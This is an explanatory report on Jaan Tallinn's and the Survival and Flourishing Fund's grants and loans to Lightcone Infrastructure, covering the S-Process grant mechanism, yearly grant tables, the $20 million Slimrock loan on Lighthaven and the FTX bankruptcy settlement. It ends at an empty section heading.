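# Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as Funders of Lightcone Infrastructure and Lighthaven

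## Who are Tallinn, SFF and Lightcone, and how is an SFF grant decided?

Lightcone Infrastructure is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, led by Oliver Habryka. It runs LessWrong, an internet forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence around which the "rationalist" community grew up. It also runs Lighthaven, formerly a hotel called the Rose Garden Inn, where rationalists and AI safety researchers now hold conferences and workshops. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor, has helped pay for both. He funds grants to Lightcone that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends, and a company with ties to him lent $20 million against Lighthaven.

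Tallinn was a founding engineer of Skype and the file-sharing program Kazaa, according to SCAI's conference biography *Jaan TALLINN* (2023). He later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, which both work on threats to humanity's survival. In *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk*, podcast host Steve Hsu calls him a billionaire and an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. Tallinn has made some of his donations in cryptocurrency. Fortune (2020) reported that the AI company Faculty, which accepted one, had to find someone who knew how to account for it.

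In 2020 Tallinn made a five-year pledge, and by its last year the amount depended on the price of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) puts his commitment for 2024 at $42 million, which is 20,000 times ether's lowest price that year. He gave $51 million and spent another $2 million on administration and philanthropic software.

Tallinn's main concern is AI. In *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018* (2018), he said the argument that had persuaded him most was recursive self-improvement, the idea that an AI could build better versions of itself. Asked why so much of his money goes to the United States, he said that there were more options there, and that when he took up AI safety, nearly everyone who knew the subject lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. Lightcone is based in the Bay Area and serves that community.

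### What SFF is

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, organises people to evaluate them and publishes recommendations, and donors then pay the grants. SFF grew out of the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a charity that had been making grants from Tallinn's donations. BERI announced that it would hand that work over, with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher and one of BERI's founders, in charge of the transfer. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from BERI, which had also come from Tallinn.

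SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account at a public charity from which the donor proposes grants. A sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, develops the software and handles some payments. SFF's first round, in late 2019, distributed $2.01 million, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. SFF expects its main 2026 round to total $63.64 million. That round has a second large funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

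### The S-Process, step by step

SFF calls its method for deciding grants the S-Process, short for "simulation process". An organisation must apply for each new round, even if it has received grants before. It must be a company or a charity, or have a charity that agrees to receive the money for it. In *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a 2026 conversation with Habryka, Austin Chen called the application the most complicated he had ever seen.

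The applicant then needs a Speculation Grant, a quick early payment that also makes the application eligible for evaluation by SFF's panels. As of February 2025, about 40 people, called Speculators, could make these grants from a combined budget of about $20 million, according to *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*. All of the money is Tallinn's. One Speculator, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, told his blog's readers that he had $200,000 to distribute "in any way I see fit". SFF reports that over 95% of the applications its panels evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant. The rest were mainly added by hand by panel members, which is rare.

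The early money is an advance on any grant recommended in the round. If an applicant has received $Y from Speculators and is later recommended for $Z, it gets a further $(Z − Y), or nothing if Y is larger. The panel's rating of a grant also affects the Speculator's budget. In SFF's example, a Speculator with a $200,000 budget grants $50,000, the panel rates the grant well, and the budget ends up at $249,000. A Speculator who wants influence next year therefore has a reason to guess what the panel will like.

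The panel consists of Recommenders, whom SFF invites after drawing up a list of candidates with the funders. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve Recommenders: six on a Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of power, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with people who lack power. Each Recommender enters a marginal value function for every applicant they want to fund. This is a curve showing how much they value each extra dollar given to that applicant. In 2021, Recommenders drew the curve by setting the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between those two points. The curve can fall or stay level as funding increases, but it cannot rise. Recommenders discuss their disagreements in meetings and revise their curves until the round closes.

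The funder draws similar curves for the Recommenders, showing the value they place on each extra dollar a Recommender gets to allocate. The software then simulates the spending in small increments. Each increment goes to the Recommender the funder most values funding at that point, and then to the applicant that Recommender most values funding, given what everyone has already received.

An invented example makes this easier to follow. Suppose that two Recommenders, Ana and Ben, are judging two applicants, a forum and a laboratory, and that the money moves in slices of $100,000. Their values per dollar are:

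| (invented figures) | Forum, first $100,000 | Forum, second $100,000 | Laboratory, first $100,000 | Laboratory, second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |

The funder trusts Ana slightly more than Ben, and under the funder's curves Ana allocates the first and third slices and Ben the second. Ana gives the first slice to the forum, because she values it at 10 there and 5 at the laboratory. Ben gives the second to the laboratory, because he values it at 10 there and only 2 at the forum, which already has its first slice. Ana gives the third to the forum, because a second slice is worth 6 to her there and 3 at the laboratory. The forum ends with $200,000 and the laboratory with $100,000. If a Speculator had already paid the forum $50,000, the forum would now get only the remaining $150,000.

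Averaging the two opinions would have reversed this. The forum's slices would be worth 7 and 4 and the laboratory's 7.5 and 5.5, so the laboratory would have received $200,000 of the same $300,000. An applicant benefits in the S-Process from having one strong supporter whom the funder trusts, and lukewarm opinions from other Recommenders do little harm. In the actual 2025 round, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, got a recommendation of $1,607,000, of which the three Freedom Track Recommenders accounted for $1,561,000. Since 2024 SFF has also run a simulated "mean" Recommender that uses the average, but it attributes to that Recommender only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million it recommended in 2025.

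At the end, the funder can look at the result, ask what another million would buy, and change the total. Habryka, Chen's guest, considers this the design's best feature because a donor sees where the money would go before committing any of it. In 2024 and 2025, the funder could also adjust individual grants before they became final.

### Two other routes to the money

Since 2024 SFF has had an Initiative Committee, which takes no applications and approaches recipients itself. SFF's *Initiative Committee* page lists as participants Tallinn, the SFF advisors Critch and Eric Rogstad, and two to five anonymous voters who approve or reject each grant. Lightcone was among its recipients in 2024. The committee's listed grants for that year total about $16.6 million, all from Tallinn, compared with $19.86 million for the main S-Process round. For these grants, SFF publishes no breakdown by track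 and no list of who voted.

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. With a matching pledge, an applicant agrees to receive part of its recommended funding only as a match for outside donations, at a rate it chooses. At a rate of 2, the funder gives two dollars for every outside dollar. The applicant also names a baseline amount that it wants as an ordinary grant. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* gives the example of an organisation with a $35,000 baseline, a rate of 2 and a target of $50,000 in outside gifts. If the round recommends $100,000 for it, $35,000 is an ordinary grant, and the organisation must raise $32,500 elsewhere to receive the other $65,000 in full.

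Applicants accept the risk because the software estimates how much outside money a pledge would draw in and raises their value curves in proportion. Partial matches count if at least $10,000 is due in a quarter. The pledge is not legally binding, and the funder makes the final decision on payment.

A grantee cannot unlock a pledge with money that comes, directly or indirectly, from a funder of the same round. When Tallinn was the only funder, this rule excluded only his own donations. If SFF applies the rule unchanged in 2026, it will also exclude Moskovitz's, and a grantee that already relies on the two men will have to find a third source. The scheme is meant to make grantees seek other donors. Tallinn wrote in 2025 that he wanted applicants to "fundraise more widely", since SFF's money was becoming "ridiculously contested".

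### Who decides

Tallinn delegates the comparison of applicants but keeps most of the other decisions. He has a say in who the Recommenders are, he or an SFF advisor picks the Speculators, and he sets the weight of each Recommender, the size of the round and the final adjustments. SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) records that he was the only funder that year, and he was again in 2025. The weights matter a great deal. SFF had estimated $2–4 million for the Freedom Track in 2025 but recommended $13.99 million through its three Recommenders. SFF breaks down the results by track, not by person, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a grant comes from a Recommender's enthusiasm and how much from Tallinn's trust in that Recommender.

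The people who run SFF also have power through its rules. Habryka complained to Chen that Critch, Rogstad and Ethan Ashkie, who heads Survival and Flourishing Corp, had stopped all Speculation Grants to advocacy organisations during the 2026 round. He said about 25 groups had been expecting the money, and guessed that the delayed grants totalled between $3 million and $10 million. Habryka was an insider but also a rival, as he was planning a competing platform at the time, which he launched in July 2026 as Lightcone Commons.

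The fullest account from inside the panel comes from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a Recommender four times since 2021. In the 2021 round, one Recommender directed about twice as much money as another, and the panel struggled to find enough good places to put it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports better software, more money and far better applicants. But more than 200 applications remained after the initial filter, and SFF asks Recommenders for about 30 hours of work, which is nine minutes per application before counting meetings. He has regularly worked more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time. Part of the problem is SFF's rule that every Recommender must at least skim every application with a Speculation Grant. Habryka calls this "insane" and would let people specialise.

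Mowshowitz writes that the process "was clearly breaking down" under the load, though he still views SFF positively overall. He has ties to both Tallinn and Lightcone. Tallinn made him an unconditional gift of $200,000 through the Initiative Committee in 2024, and he is an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, which pays its evaluators 2% of the money they direct. His description of the workload is still easy to believe, since the arithmetic alone nearly proves it. With so little time, Recommenders probably rely on what they already know about an applicant, and few applicants can be as familiar to this panel as Lightcone, which runs LessWrong.

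Habryka is more involved in SFF's grantmaking than most grantees. He designed the Speculation Grants system with Critch, SFF lists him as a Speculator, and he was a Recommender in the second round of 2021, which also funded Lightcone. Recommenders in that round declared their conflicts of interest at the start, and the others voted on each one. A Recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant, but otherwise stayed out of the discussion and could not direct money to it. Recusal hurts an applicant's chances less than it would under a majority vote, because one other keen Recommender is enough to get it funded. SFF describes a narrower safeguard for Speculators. When someone is both a Speculator and a Recommender, the software removes their valuations before it scores the grants they made as a Speculator.

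## How much have SFF and Tallinn granted to Lightcone, and when?

Between 2021 and 2026, SFF recommended about $6.6 million in ordinary grants from Tallinn for Lightcone's general support. It recommended another $1.14 million in matching pledges, which Lightcone gets only if it raises money elsewhere. Tallinn and SFF had put $1.7 million into LessWrong before Lightcone appeared in the records under its own name. Tallinn's yearly amount was highest in 2024 and has fallen in both rounds since. In the 2026 round, SFF recommended more than four times as much from Moskovitz as from Tallinn.

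The table below shows every row for LessWrong or Lightcone itself in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's full grant list. "H1" and "H2" are the first and second halves of a year, and ‡ marks a matching pledge. CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a charity that teaches reasoning skills and for years received grants on Lightcone's behalf.

| Round | Recipient | Source | Amount | Receiving charity |
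|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019-Q3 | LessWrong 2.0 | SFF's donor-advised fund | $260,000 | CFAR |
| 2020-H1 | LessWrong | SFF's donor-advised fund | $290,000 | CFAR |
| 2020-H1 | LessWrong | Jaan Tallinn | $110,000 | CFAR |
| 2020-H1 | LessWrong | Jed McCaleb | $30,000 | CFAR |
| 2021-H1 | LessWrong | Jaan Tallinn | $1,055,000 | CFAR |
| 2021-H2 | Lightcone | Jaan Tallinn | $380,000 | CFAR |
| 2021-H2 | Lightcone | The Casey and Family Foundation | $500,000 | CFAR |
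| 2022-H2 | Lightcone | Jaan Tallinn | $1,000,000 | CFAR |
| 2023-H1 | Lightcone | Jaan Tallinn | $1,733,000 | CFAR |
| 2023-H2 | Lightcone | Jaan Tallinn | $410,000 | CFAR |
| Initiative Committee 2024 | Lightcone | Jaan Tallinn | $1,720,000 | CFAR |
| Initiative Committee 2024 | Lightcone (flexHEG prototyping) | Jaan Tallinn | $200,000 | CFAR |
| SFF-2024 | Lightcone | Jaan Tallinn | $513,500 | Lightcone |
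| SFF-2025 | Lightcone | Jaan Tallinn | $661,000 + $650,000‡ | Lightcone |
| SFF-2026 | Lightcone | Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz | $178,000 + $493,000‡ and $3,011,000 | Lightcone |

LessWrong received a large share of SFF's money while SFF was small. SFF lists six grants for 2019-Q3, totaling $880,000, and LessWrong received 30% of that. In 2020-H1, LessWrong received $430,000 of $1.82 million, or 24%. Outside donors played a minor part in those years. McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave $30,000, and the Casey and Family Foundation made its only listed grant, $500,000, in 2021.

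### Adding up Tallinn's part

Tallinn's ordinary grants for Lightcone's general support, in order of round, are:

$380,000 + $1,000,000 + $1,733,000 + $410,000 + $1,720,000 + $513,500 + $661,000 + $178,000 = $6,595,500

The two matching pledges add $650,000 + $493,000 = $1,143,000. If Lightcone meets the conditions in full, the total is $7,738,500.

A broader count is also defensible. It would include $1,165,000 that Tallinn gave LessWrong under his own name and $550,000 that LessWrong received from SFF's donor-advised fund, which began with Tallinn's money. It would also include the $200,000 for flexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), which are safeguards built into AI chips so that others can check or limit how the chips are used. Including all of these brings the total to about $9.65 million, the highest figure the list supports.

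Both totals exclude three smaller grants because SFF lists them under individuals' names. Jacob Lagerros received two grants of $100,000 each for flexHEG prototyping in 2024, and "Elizabeth Van Nostrand c/o Lightcone" received $25,000 in 2022.

### The peak in 2024 and the fall since

The next table groups Tallinn's general support by the year of the round. The last column compares it with the round totals in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and later announcements, with the Initiative Committee's grants added for 2024. The totals for 2021 to 2023 include some money from other donors, so Lightcone's share of Tallinn's own giving in those years was slightly higher than shown. The 2026 comparison uses only Tallinn's part of the round.

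| Year of round | Ordinary grants | Matching pledges | Total | Share of the year's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (LessWrong and Lightcone) | $1,435,000 | none | $1,435,000 | 7.4% |
| 2022 | $1,000,000 | none | $1,000,000 | 5.5% |
| 2023 | $2,143,000 | none | $2,143,000 | 5.1% |
| 2024 | $2,233,500 | none | $2,233,500 | 6.1% |
| 2025 | $661,000 | $650,000 | $1,311,000 | 3.8% |
| 2026 | $178,000 | $493,000 | $671,000 | 2.0% |

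Two large grants account for most of the 2023 and 2024 figures. Lightcone received $1,733,000 in 2023-H1, making it one of the three best-funded organisations in that round. In 2024, the Initiative Committee granted it $1,720,000, the committee's second-largest grant of the year after $4 million to Mila, an AI institute in Quebec.

Tallinn's S-Process funding for Lightcone had already fallen from $2,143,000 in 2023 to $513,500 in 2024, but the 2024 total hides this drop because 77% of it came from the committee. The 2024 panel may have given less because it knew Lightcone would also receive the committee's money. SFF had made a similar adjustment in 2023-H2, when it ran its round alongside Lightspeed Grants, another programme funded by Tallinn, and fed Lightspeed's amounts into its own process to avoid over-funding anyone who had applied to both (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). The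 committee seems to have made its 2024 grants first, since they still went through CFAR while the S-Process grant went to Lightcone directly, but SFF does not publish the committee's dates, so this is a guess.

Lightcone had been awarded most of its 2024 S-Process money before the panel finished. The Survival and Flourishing Fund records an earlier Speculation Grant of $420,000, an advance on the final amount, to which the panel added $93,500. In 2023-H2, $250,000 of the $410,000 had also been awarded earlier as a Speculation Grant.

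Lightcone's support on the 2024 and 2025 panels came overwhelmingly from the Main Track, which accounted for $439,000 of its recommendation in 2024 and $1,245,000 in 2025. The Freedom Track contributed $54,000 over the two years, the Fairness Track contributed nothing, and the simulated "mean" Recommender made up the rest. Lightcone is therefore exposed to changes in the Main Track's membership or in how much Tallinn trusts its members.

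The 2025 recommendation of $1,311,000 was more than double the previous S-Process amount, but half of it was conditional. The total is the same in both of SFF's records, but the split differs. The full list shows a $650,000 pledge, while the 2025 announcement shows a $500,000 pledge and a $150,000 Speculation Grant.

The most likely explanation is that the Speculation Grant was a matching pledge, and that SFF combined the two in the list. The 2025 announcement has a category for such grants, worth $0.88 million across the round. The same adjustment reconciles the figures for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its pledge is $1,392,000 in the announcement and $1,607,000 in the list, and the $215,000 difference equals its Speculation Grant.

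Lightcone had chosen a matching rate of 0.25, the lowest available, so each outside dollar would bring in 25 cents from Tallinn. It needed $2 million in outside donations by March 31, 2026 to collect the full $500,000. If the same rate applied to the other $150,000, it needed $2.6 million in total to collect both amounts.

### Reading the 2026 row

The 2026 row has two sources, "Jaan Tallinn & Dustin Moskovitz", and three sums: $178,000, a pledge of $493,000, and $3,011,000. The sums probably follow the order of the names, which would make the first two Tallinn's and the last Moskovitz's.

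The 2023-H2 round supports this. SFF's announcement for that round gave each funder a separate column, which showed $162,000 from the Future of Life Institute and $179,000 from Tallinn for AI Impacts, a research group. The full list shows this grant as "$162,000 and $179,000" and names the institute first. The other three grants that the two funders shared in that round follow the same order.

The 2026 rows also support this reading. When Tallinn is the only source, a pledge often follows his grant. In the 70 rows that name both Tallinn and Moskovitz, pledges follow only the first sum. That sum is almost certainly Tallinn's, because it would be odd for Moskovitz to have made every pledge in the shared rows while Tallinn made all the others.

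On that reading, the 2026 rows add up to about $34.1 million from Tallinn, including pledges, and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. The total of $63.1 million is close to the $63.64 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects to distribute in the main round. SFF had estimated $14–28 million. Its call for applications named only Tallinn as the funder, so applicants couldn't tell from it that a second donor would nearly double the money.

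Lightcone gained the most from Moskovitz's arrival, receiving $3,011,000 from him. This was the largest sum either man gave to any recipient in the round, and about a tenth of everything Moskovitz gave. His next-largest grant was $1,723,000, to the Effective Institutions Project. Fourteen organisations received more from Tallinn than Lightcone did, even counting Lightcone's pledge.

Tallinn's total budget in 2026 was $34.1 million, almost the same as the $34.33 million SFF recommended from him in 2025, but his money for Lightcone fell by about half, from $1,311,000 to $671,000. The panel or Tallinn may have thought less of Lightcone than the year before, or Moskovitz's grant may have crowded out Tallinn's. With $3 million coming from Moskovitz, another dollar from Tallinn would rank lower on the Recommenders' value curves. The second explanation fits the size of Moskovitz's grant better,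 but the published figures are not enough to confirm it. Nearly three-quarters of Tallinn's 2026 money for Lightcone is also conditional, so his guaranteed support is only $178,000, the smallest in any round that funded Lightcone under its own name.

### Grants that Lightcone receives for others

Lightcone also acts as the receiving charity for projects and researchers who need one. SFF lists these grants under the project's name, with Lightcone in the last column:

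| Round | Project | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF-2024 | Macrostrategy Research Initiative | Tallinn | $170,000 |
| SFF-2025 | AI Lab Watch | Tallinn | $371,000 |
| SFF-2025 | Missing Measures | Tallinn | $338,000 |
| SFF-2025 | John Wentworth's research | Tallinn | $258,000 |
| SFF-2025 | David Lorell's research | Tallinn | $230,000 |
| SFF-2026 | Missing Measures | Tallinn & Moskovitz | $70,000 and $206,000 |
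| SFF-2026 | GD Research | Tallinn | $100,000 |

These grants come to $1,743,000, of which $1,537,000 came from Tallinn. Each one supports the named project, so the money is not part of Lightcone's budget or its grant total.

The distinction matters most in 2025. A search of that year's records for Lightcone as the receiving charity would return $2,508,000, nearly twice what SFF recommended for Lightcone itself. For rounds before 2024, the same search would return nothing, because the money went to CFAR. CFAR's totals can't be used instead, because they include grants for its own work. In 2021-H1, CFAR was due $1,207,000 for its own work as well as the $1,055,000 for LessWrong.

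### From a recommendation to a payment

These figures are all recommendations, and some recommendations never become payments. In both 2024 and 2025, SFF warned that a grant might fall through if Tallinn found it too difficult or time-consuming to complete. Survival and Flourishing Corp can also object to a grant and decline to help with it, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026). The records don't suggest that either happened to a Lightcone grant. Lightcone's ordinary grants probably went through, since many rounds have funded it. The pledges are less certain, because SFF does not list how much each recipient claimed.

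SFF is also inconsistent about which figure it lists when a Speculation Grant exceeds the panel's final recommendation. For the Macrostrategy Research Initiative in 2024, it listed the $170,000 Speculation Grant rather than the $154,000 the panel recommended. In 2025, it listed the panel's $60,000, although the initiative had already been awarded $80,000. This doesn't affect Lightcone's totals, because its Speculation Grants in 2023-H2, 2024 and 2025 were all smaller than the final recommendations.

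The name of a round doesn't reliably show when its money reached Lightcone. Speculation Grants arrive before the panel's decision, and most of the rest arrives after it. When SFF announced the 2025 results, it had distributed only $6.15 million of the $34.33 million it was recommending. A matching pledge can take longer, and Lightcone's 2025 pledge ran into the following year. The yearly table therefore shows when SFF and Tallinn made their decisions, and Lightcone's income in a given calendar year could be quite different. The 2026 figures may grow, since SFF planned three themed rounds that year besides the main one.

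The list gives "general support" as the purpose of every grant to Lightcone except the flexHEG grant. Lightcone can choose to spend general support on the forum, the campus, salaries or debts. The list has no grant earmarked for Lighthaven, and it leaves out loans, including the $20 million secured on the property.

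## How was Lighthaven paid for, and what is Tallinn's part as lender?

Slimrock Investments, a Singapore company owned by Tallinn, lent $20 million for Lighthaven. The loan covered the full price of the Rose Garden Inn in November 2022 and about half the cost of renovating it. Lightcone owns the campus through a subsidiary and pays 5% interest, or $1 million a year. Two years' interest fell due in 2025, so Lightcone owed Slimrock more that year than SFF recommended that Tallinn give it.

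### The purchase and FTX's deposit

The inn was not for sale when Lightcone's staff spotted it on satellite pictures and approached the owners, according to *Lighthaven DC* (2026), a LessWrong post on whether Washington could support a similar venue. The inn already had a hotel licence and a history of hosting events, so Lightcone could run conferences there without a zoning change.

Lightcone was then a project inside CFAR. Throughout 2022, CFAR discussed the purchase with the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The foundation wired $500,000 on July 13 and another $500,000 on August 18 to a title company, which holds a buyer's money until a sale closes. A subsidiary, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC, completed the purchase on about November 4, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

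FTX's bankruptcy estate, which recovers money for the exchange's creditors, later alleged that the $1 million deposit was a loan and that there was no evidence it had been repaid. Habryka answered that Lightcone had never owned the money. He said the title company should have returned it around the time FTX collapsed, but could no longer reach anyone there. The financing fits his account, since Slimrock's loan covered the entire price without the deposit.

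FTX's encouragement probably mattered more than its deposit. Habryka writes in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), a fundraising appeal, that FTX was a funder that never paid for Lighthaven directly but urged Lightcone to expand aggressively. In hindsight, he thinks the campus would have made sense without FTX, but he doubts that anyone would have taken the risk of funding it.

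### What the $20 million bought

Slimrock's role became public through county property records. In 2023 a LessWrong user found the company there and asked about it in *Who is Slimrock Investments Pte. Ltd*. The user had also found Slimrock at number 2,229 on FTX's list of creditors. After getting a reply, the user was not surprised by the loan or the FTX listing, reasoning that a fellow effective altruist (a member of a movement that tries to do the most good with its money) was a more likely lender than a commercial bank, and that many people had financial dealings with FTX.

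Lightcone would have had difficulty getting this loan from a bank, because the loan was 21% larger than the purchase price and banks ordinarily expect a buyer to put in some of the money. Two years later, Lightcone was having trouble borrowing against a building next door that it owned outright, because banks saw it as an unusual borrower.

Habryka has put the cost of renovations at $7–8 million, a figure that includes buying the neighbouring property. With the inn itself, the money divides roughly as follows:

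| Use | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase of the inn | $16.5 million | Slimrock's loan |
| Renovation | $3.5 million | Slimrock's loan |
| Further renovation | $3 million | Largely SFF and Open Philanthropy |
| Adjoining property | $1.2 million | Lightcone, without a mortgage |

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Slimrock's share of the $24.2 million total is 83%. Tallinn's full contribution was larger, because he also funded SFF's grants. Excluding the adjoining property, renovation cost about $6.5 million, close to the $6 million given in *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Water and mould damage had pushed the cost to around the 85th percentile of Habryka's original estimates.

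By late 2024 the campus had also lost about $1.5 million on operations, but Lightcone had saved about $2 million that it would have spent on its old rented offices. Habryka values the campus at $20 million, the same as the debt, so the net cost of the whole venture is about $2.5 million ($3 million + $1.5 million − $2 million). But he thinks most buyers would turn the campus back into an ordinary hotel and might pay only $15 million, which would raise the net cost to $7.5 million.

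### Who owns the campus

Slimrock holds two kinds of security, a deed of trust and an assignment of rents. Under a deed of trust, the borrower keeps and runs the property, but a trustee can sell it if the borrower defaults. The assignment of rents gives the lender a claim on the property's rental income, which it can collect after a default.

If Lightcone stopped paying, the trustee could put the campus up for auction. Slimrock would have first claim on the proceeds, up to the $20 million and any unpaid interest, and Lightcone would keep what remained after other creditors were paid. Slimrock could also bid at the auction, using the debt in place of cash, and would own the campus if nobody bid more. Until any such sale, Lightcone decides who uses the buildings and how to alter them, and it would benefit from any rise in their value.

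Habryka has described the arrangement differently. When people asked whether FTX's claims endangered the campus, he wrote that a company owned by Tallinn held "100% of the equity in Lighthaven", though "the details are a bit messy". Taken literally, this would make Tallinn the owner. But according to *Lighthaven DC*, Lightcone owns the property through a company called Lighthaven LLC. The deed of trust supports this, since Slimrock would have little reason to take a mortgage on a campus it already owned.

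So Lightcone owns the campus, and Slimrock is a secured lender. Habryka's remark makes sense as a loose comment on the property's value. Equity is a property's value minus the debts on it, and a $20 million campus with a $20 million loan has none, so nothing would have been left for anyone else with a claim on it.

The owner's name has also changed, which has added to the confusion. Lightcone Rose Garden LLC bought the campus in 2022, and CFAR reported the real estate and the debt in its tax filings for 2022 to 2024, as one would expect while Lightcone was a CFAR project. Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure* records that Habryka later moved the work to a new charity. Ownership of the campus evidently passed to that charity too.

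*Lighthaven DC* describes the lender as an unnamed "philanthropist", but the amount matches Slimrock's loan and the rate is the 5% that Habryka had given earlier for Tallinn's loan. Slimrock almost certainly still holds the loan. The date when the $20 million principal is due does not appear to be public.

### How the FTX claim ended

US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some payments a company made before it failed, even if the recipients did nothing wrong and have spent the money. FTX's estate sued under this law on May 13, 2024. PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) lists CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, Lightcone Rose Garden LLC and the FTX Foundation as the defendants. The suit is case 24-50066 within the main bankruptcy case, 22-11068.

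The estate sought about $5 million, made up of $4 million in grants from 2022 and the $1 million deposit. Habryka said Lightcone had spent nearly all of the grants before FTX collapsed, mostly on its offices, LessWrong and a sister forum for alignment research. Lightcone had asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to repay creditors in 2023. Open Philanthropy refused, and SFF's grant barely covered existing bills. Lightcone then offered the estate about $700,000, most of its cash and assets, and the estate rejected it without making a counter-offer.

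Habryka also admitted ignoring some of the estate's messages in 2023, on the advice of several lawyers, and now considers that advice a mistake. The parties settled by late 2024 for $1.7 million, more than twice the early offer. Legal fees added about $600,000, roughly 15% of what FTX had given.

Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp provided the $1.7 million, of which $1.29 million was an advance on future grants and $410,000 was in effect a gift. According to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Tallinn pays only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until the withheld money totals $1.29 million. SFF's published recommendations therefore overstate the cash Lightcone has received from Tallinn since the settlement.

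This also halves the cash from Lightcone's 2025 matching pledge, to 12.5 cents per outside dollar, or $325,000 at most.

### Interest and grants in 2025

Interest on the loan is due each November. Lightcone could not comfortably pay it in 2024, and the lender agreed to wait until March 2025. The next payment was due that November, so Lightcone owed two payments in 2025. Habryka warned donors that missing them would leave Lightcone in "something close to bankruptcy". Lightcone paid both. The lender apparently charged little or nothing for the delay, since Habryka puts each payment at $1 million.

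The table compares the interest with SFF's 2025 recommendation. The last column assumes that Tallinn withheld half of the ordinary grant as well as half of the match.

| | As recommended | With half withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Interest due to Slimrock | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Ordinary grant from Tallinn | $661,000 | $330,500 |
| Matching pledge, if Lightcone earned all of it | $650,000 | $325,000 |
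| Interest minus grants | $689,000 | $1,344,500 |

Lightcone thus owed Slimrock at least $689,000 more than it could receive from Tallinn through that round. The withheld $655,500 benefits Lightcone by reducing the advance for the FTX settlement, but Lightcone cannot use it to pay salaries or interest. Some of the matching money would have arrived in 2026, which widens the gap for 2025.

The double payment makes 2025 look worse than a typical year. If only one payment had been due, the recommendation would have exceeded the interest by $311,000, although the cash left after withholding would have been $344,500 less than the interest. From 2023 to 2025, SFF recommended about $5 million in ordinary grants from Tallinn for Lightcone's general support, while the loan accrued $3 million in interest. In 2026, Tallinn's probable $671,000 was less than one year's interest even before any withholding.

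### Are donors repaying Tallinn?

Some critics of the rationalist community object that people who donate to Lightcone are really paying Tallinn, who could take the renovated campus if the donations stopped. One of them adds that Tallinn gets tax deductions for giving to a charity whose largest expense is repaying a loan from him.

Donors paid much of the interest in 2025. Lighthaven took in about $3.2 million from customers and spent about $2.6 million before interest, leaving $600,000 towards the $2 million of interest due. Donations had to cover the remaining $1.4 million, which was nearly half of the $3.1 million in donations that Lightcone used that year. Some of those donations came from Tallinn, who is very rich, but other donors were also helping to pay interest to his company.

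None of this money repaid the loan. *Lighthaven DC* describes the loan as interest-only and gives the balance as still $20 million in June 2026. The critic who raised the tax point argued that the payments are instalments on a 20-year interest-free loan rather than interest, since 20 payments of $1 million would clear the debt. In that case, the two payments in 2025 would have reduced the balance to $18 million or less.

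The interest is better understood as the price of using the campus, and Lightcone would have had to pay for space anyway. It had been renting two floors of a WeWork, totaling 14,000 square feet, for about $1.2 million a year. A cheaper long lease was possible. Someone who had looked for Berkeley offices in 2023 reported asking prices of $780,000 to $900,000 a year for 20,000 square feet. But an ordinary office has no gardens or bedrooms, and a landlord might not have let Lightcone rebuild the place.

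The loan doesn't look like a good investment for Tallinn either. Habryka guessed that Tallinn's other investments had earned 10–20% a year over the previous 10 to 15 years. That would be $2–4 million a year on $20 million, compared with $1 million from Lightcone. Habryka thought that moving some money out of cryptocurrency and technology shares might make up for the lower return, but was unsure. Slimrock also bears much of the risk. If the campus sold for $15 million, Slimrock would lose $5 million of its principal, so Tallinn has a practical reason to allow a late payment before forcing a sale.

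The tax argument is weaker because Tallinn is Estonian, Slimrock is a Singapore company, and the critic offered no evidence that Tallinn claims a deduction for these grants. The claim that interest is Lightcone's largest expense holds for 2025, when the $2 million in interest exceeded the roughly $1.4 million budgeted for core staff, but not for a year with only one interest payment.

Donors may soon have to cover less of the interest. *Lighthaven DC* puts the operating profit from events and hotel stays at $850,000 in 2025. It projects that revenue will rise from $3.25 million to $3.5 million in 2026, enough for profit to cover the full $1 million in interest. That would require $150,000 of the extra $250,000 to be profit, which is plausible for a venue with high fixed costs. But fall bookings were sparse when the post appeared, and the $850,000 seems to leave out about $250,000 in property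 tax, on the assumption that Lightcone will win an exemption. Even if the projection is right, Lighthaven will cover only its interest, and Lightcone will still owe the full $20 million.

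## What replaced Open Philanthropy's money, and how few donors does Lightcone rely on?

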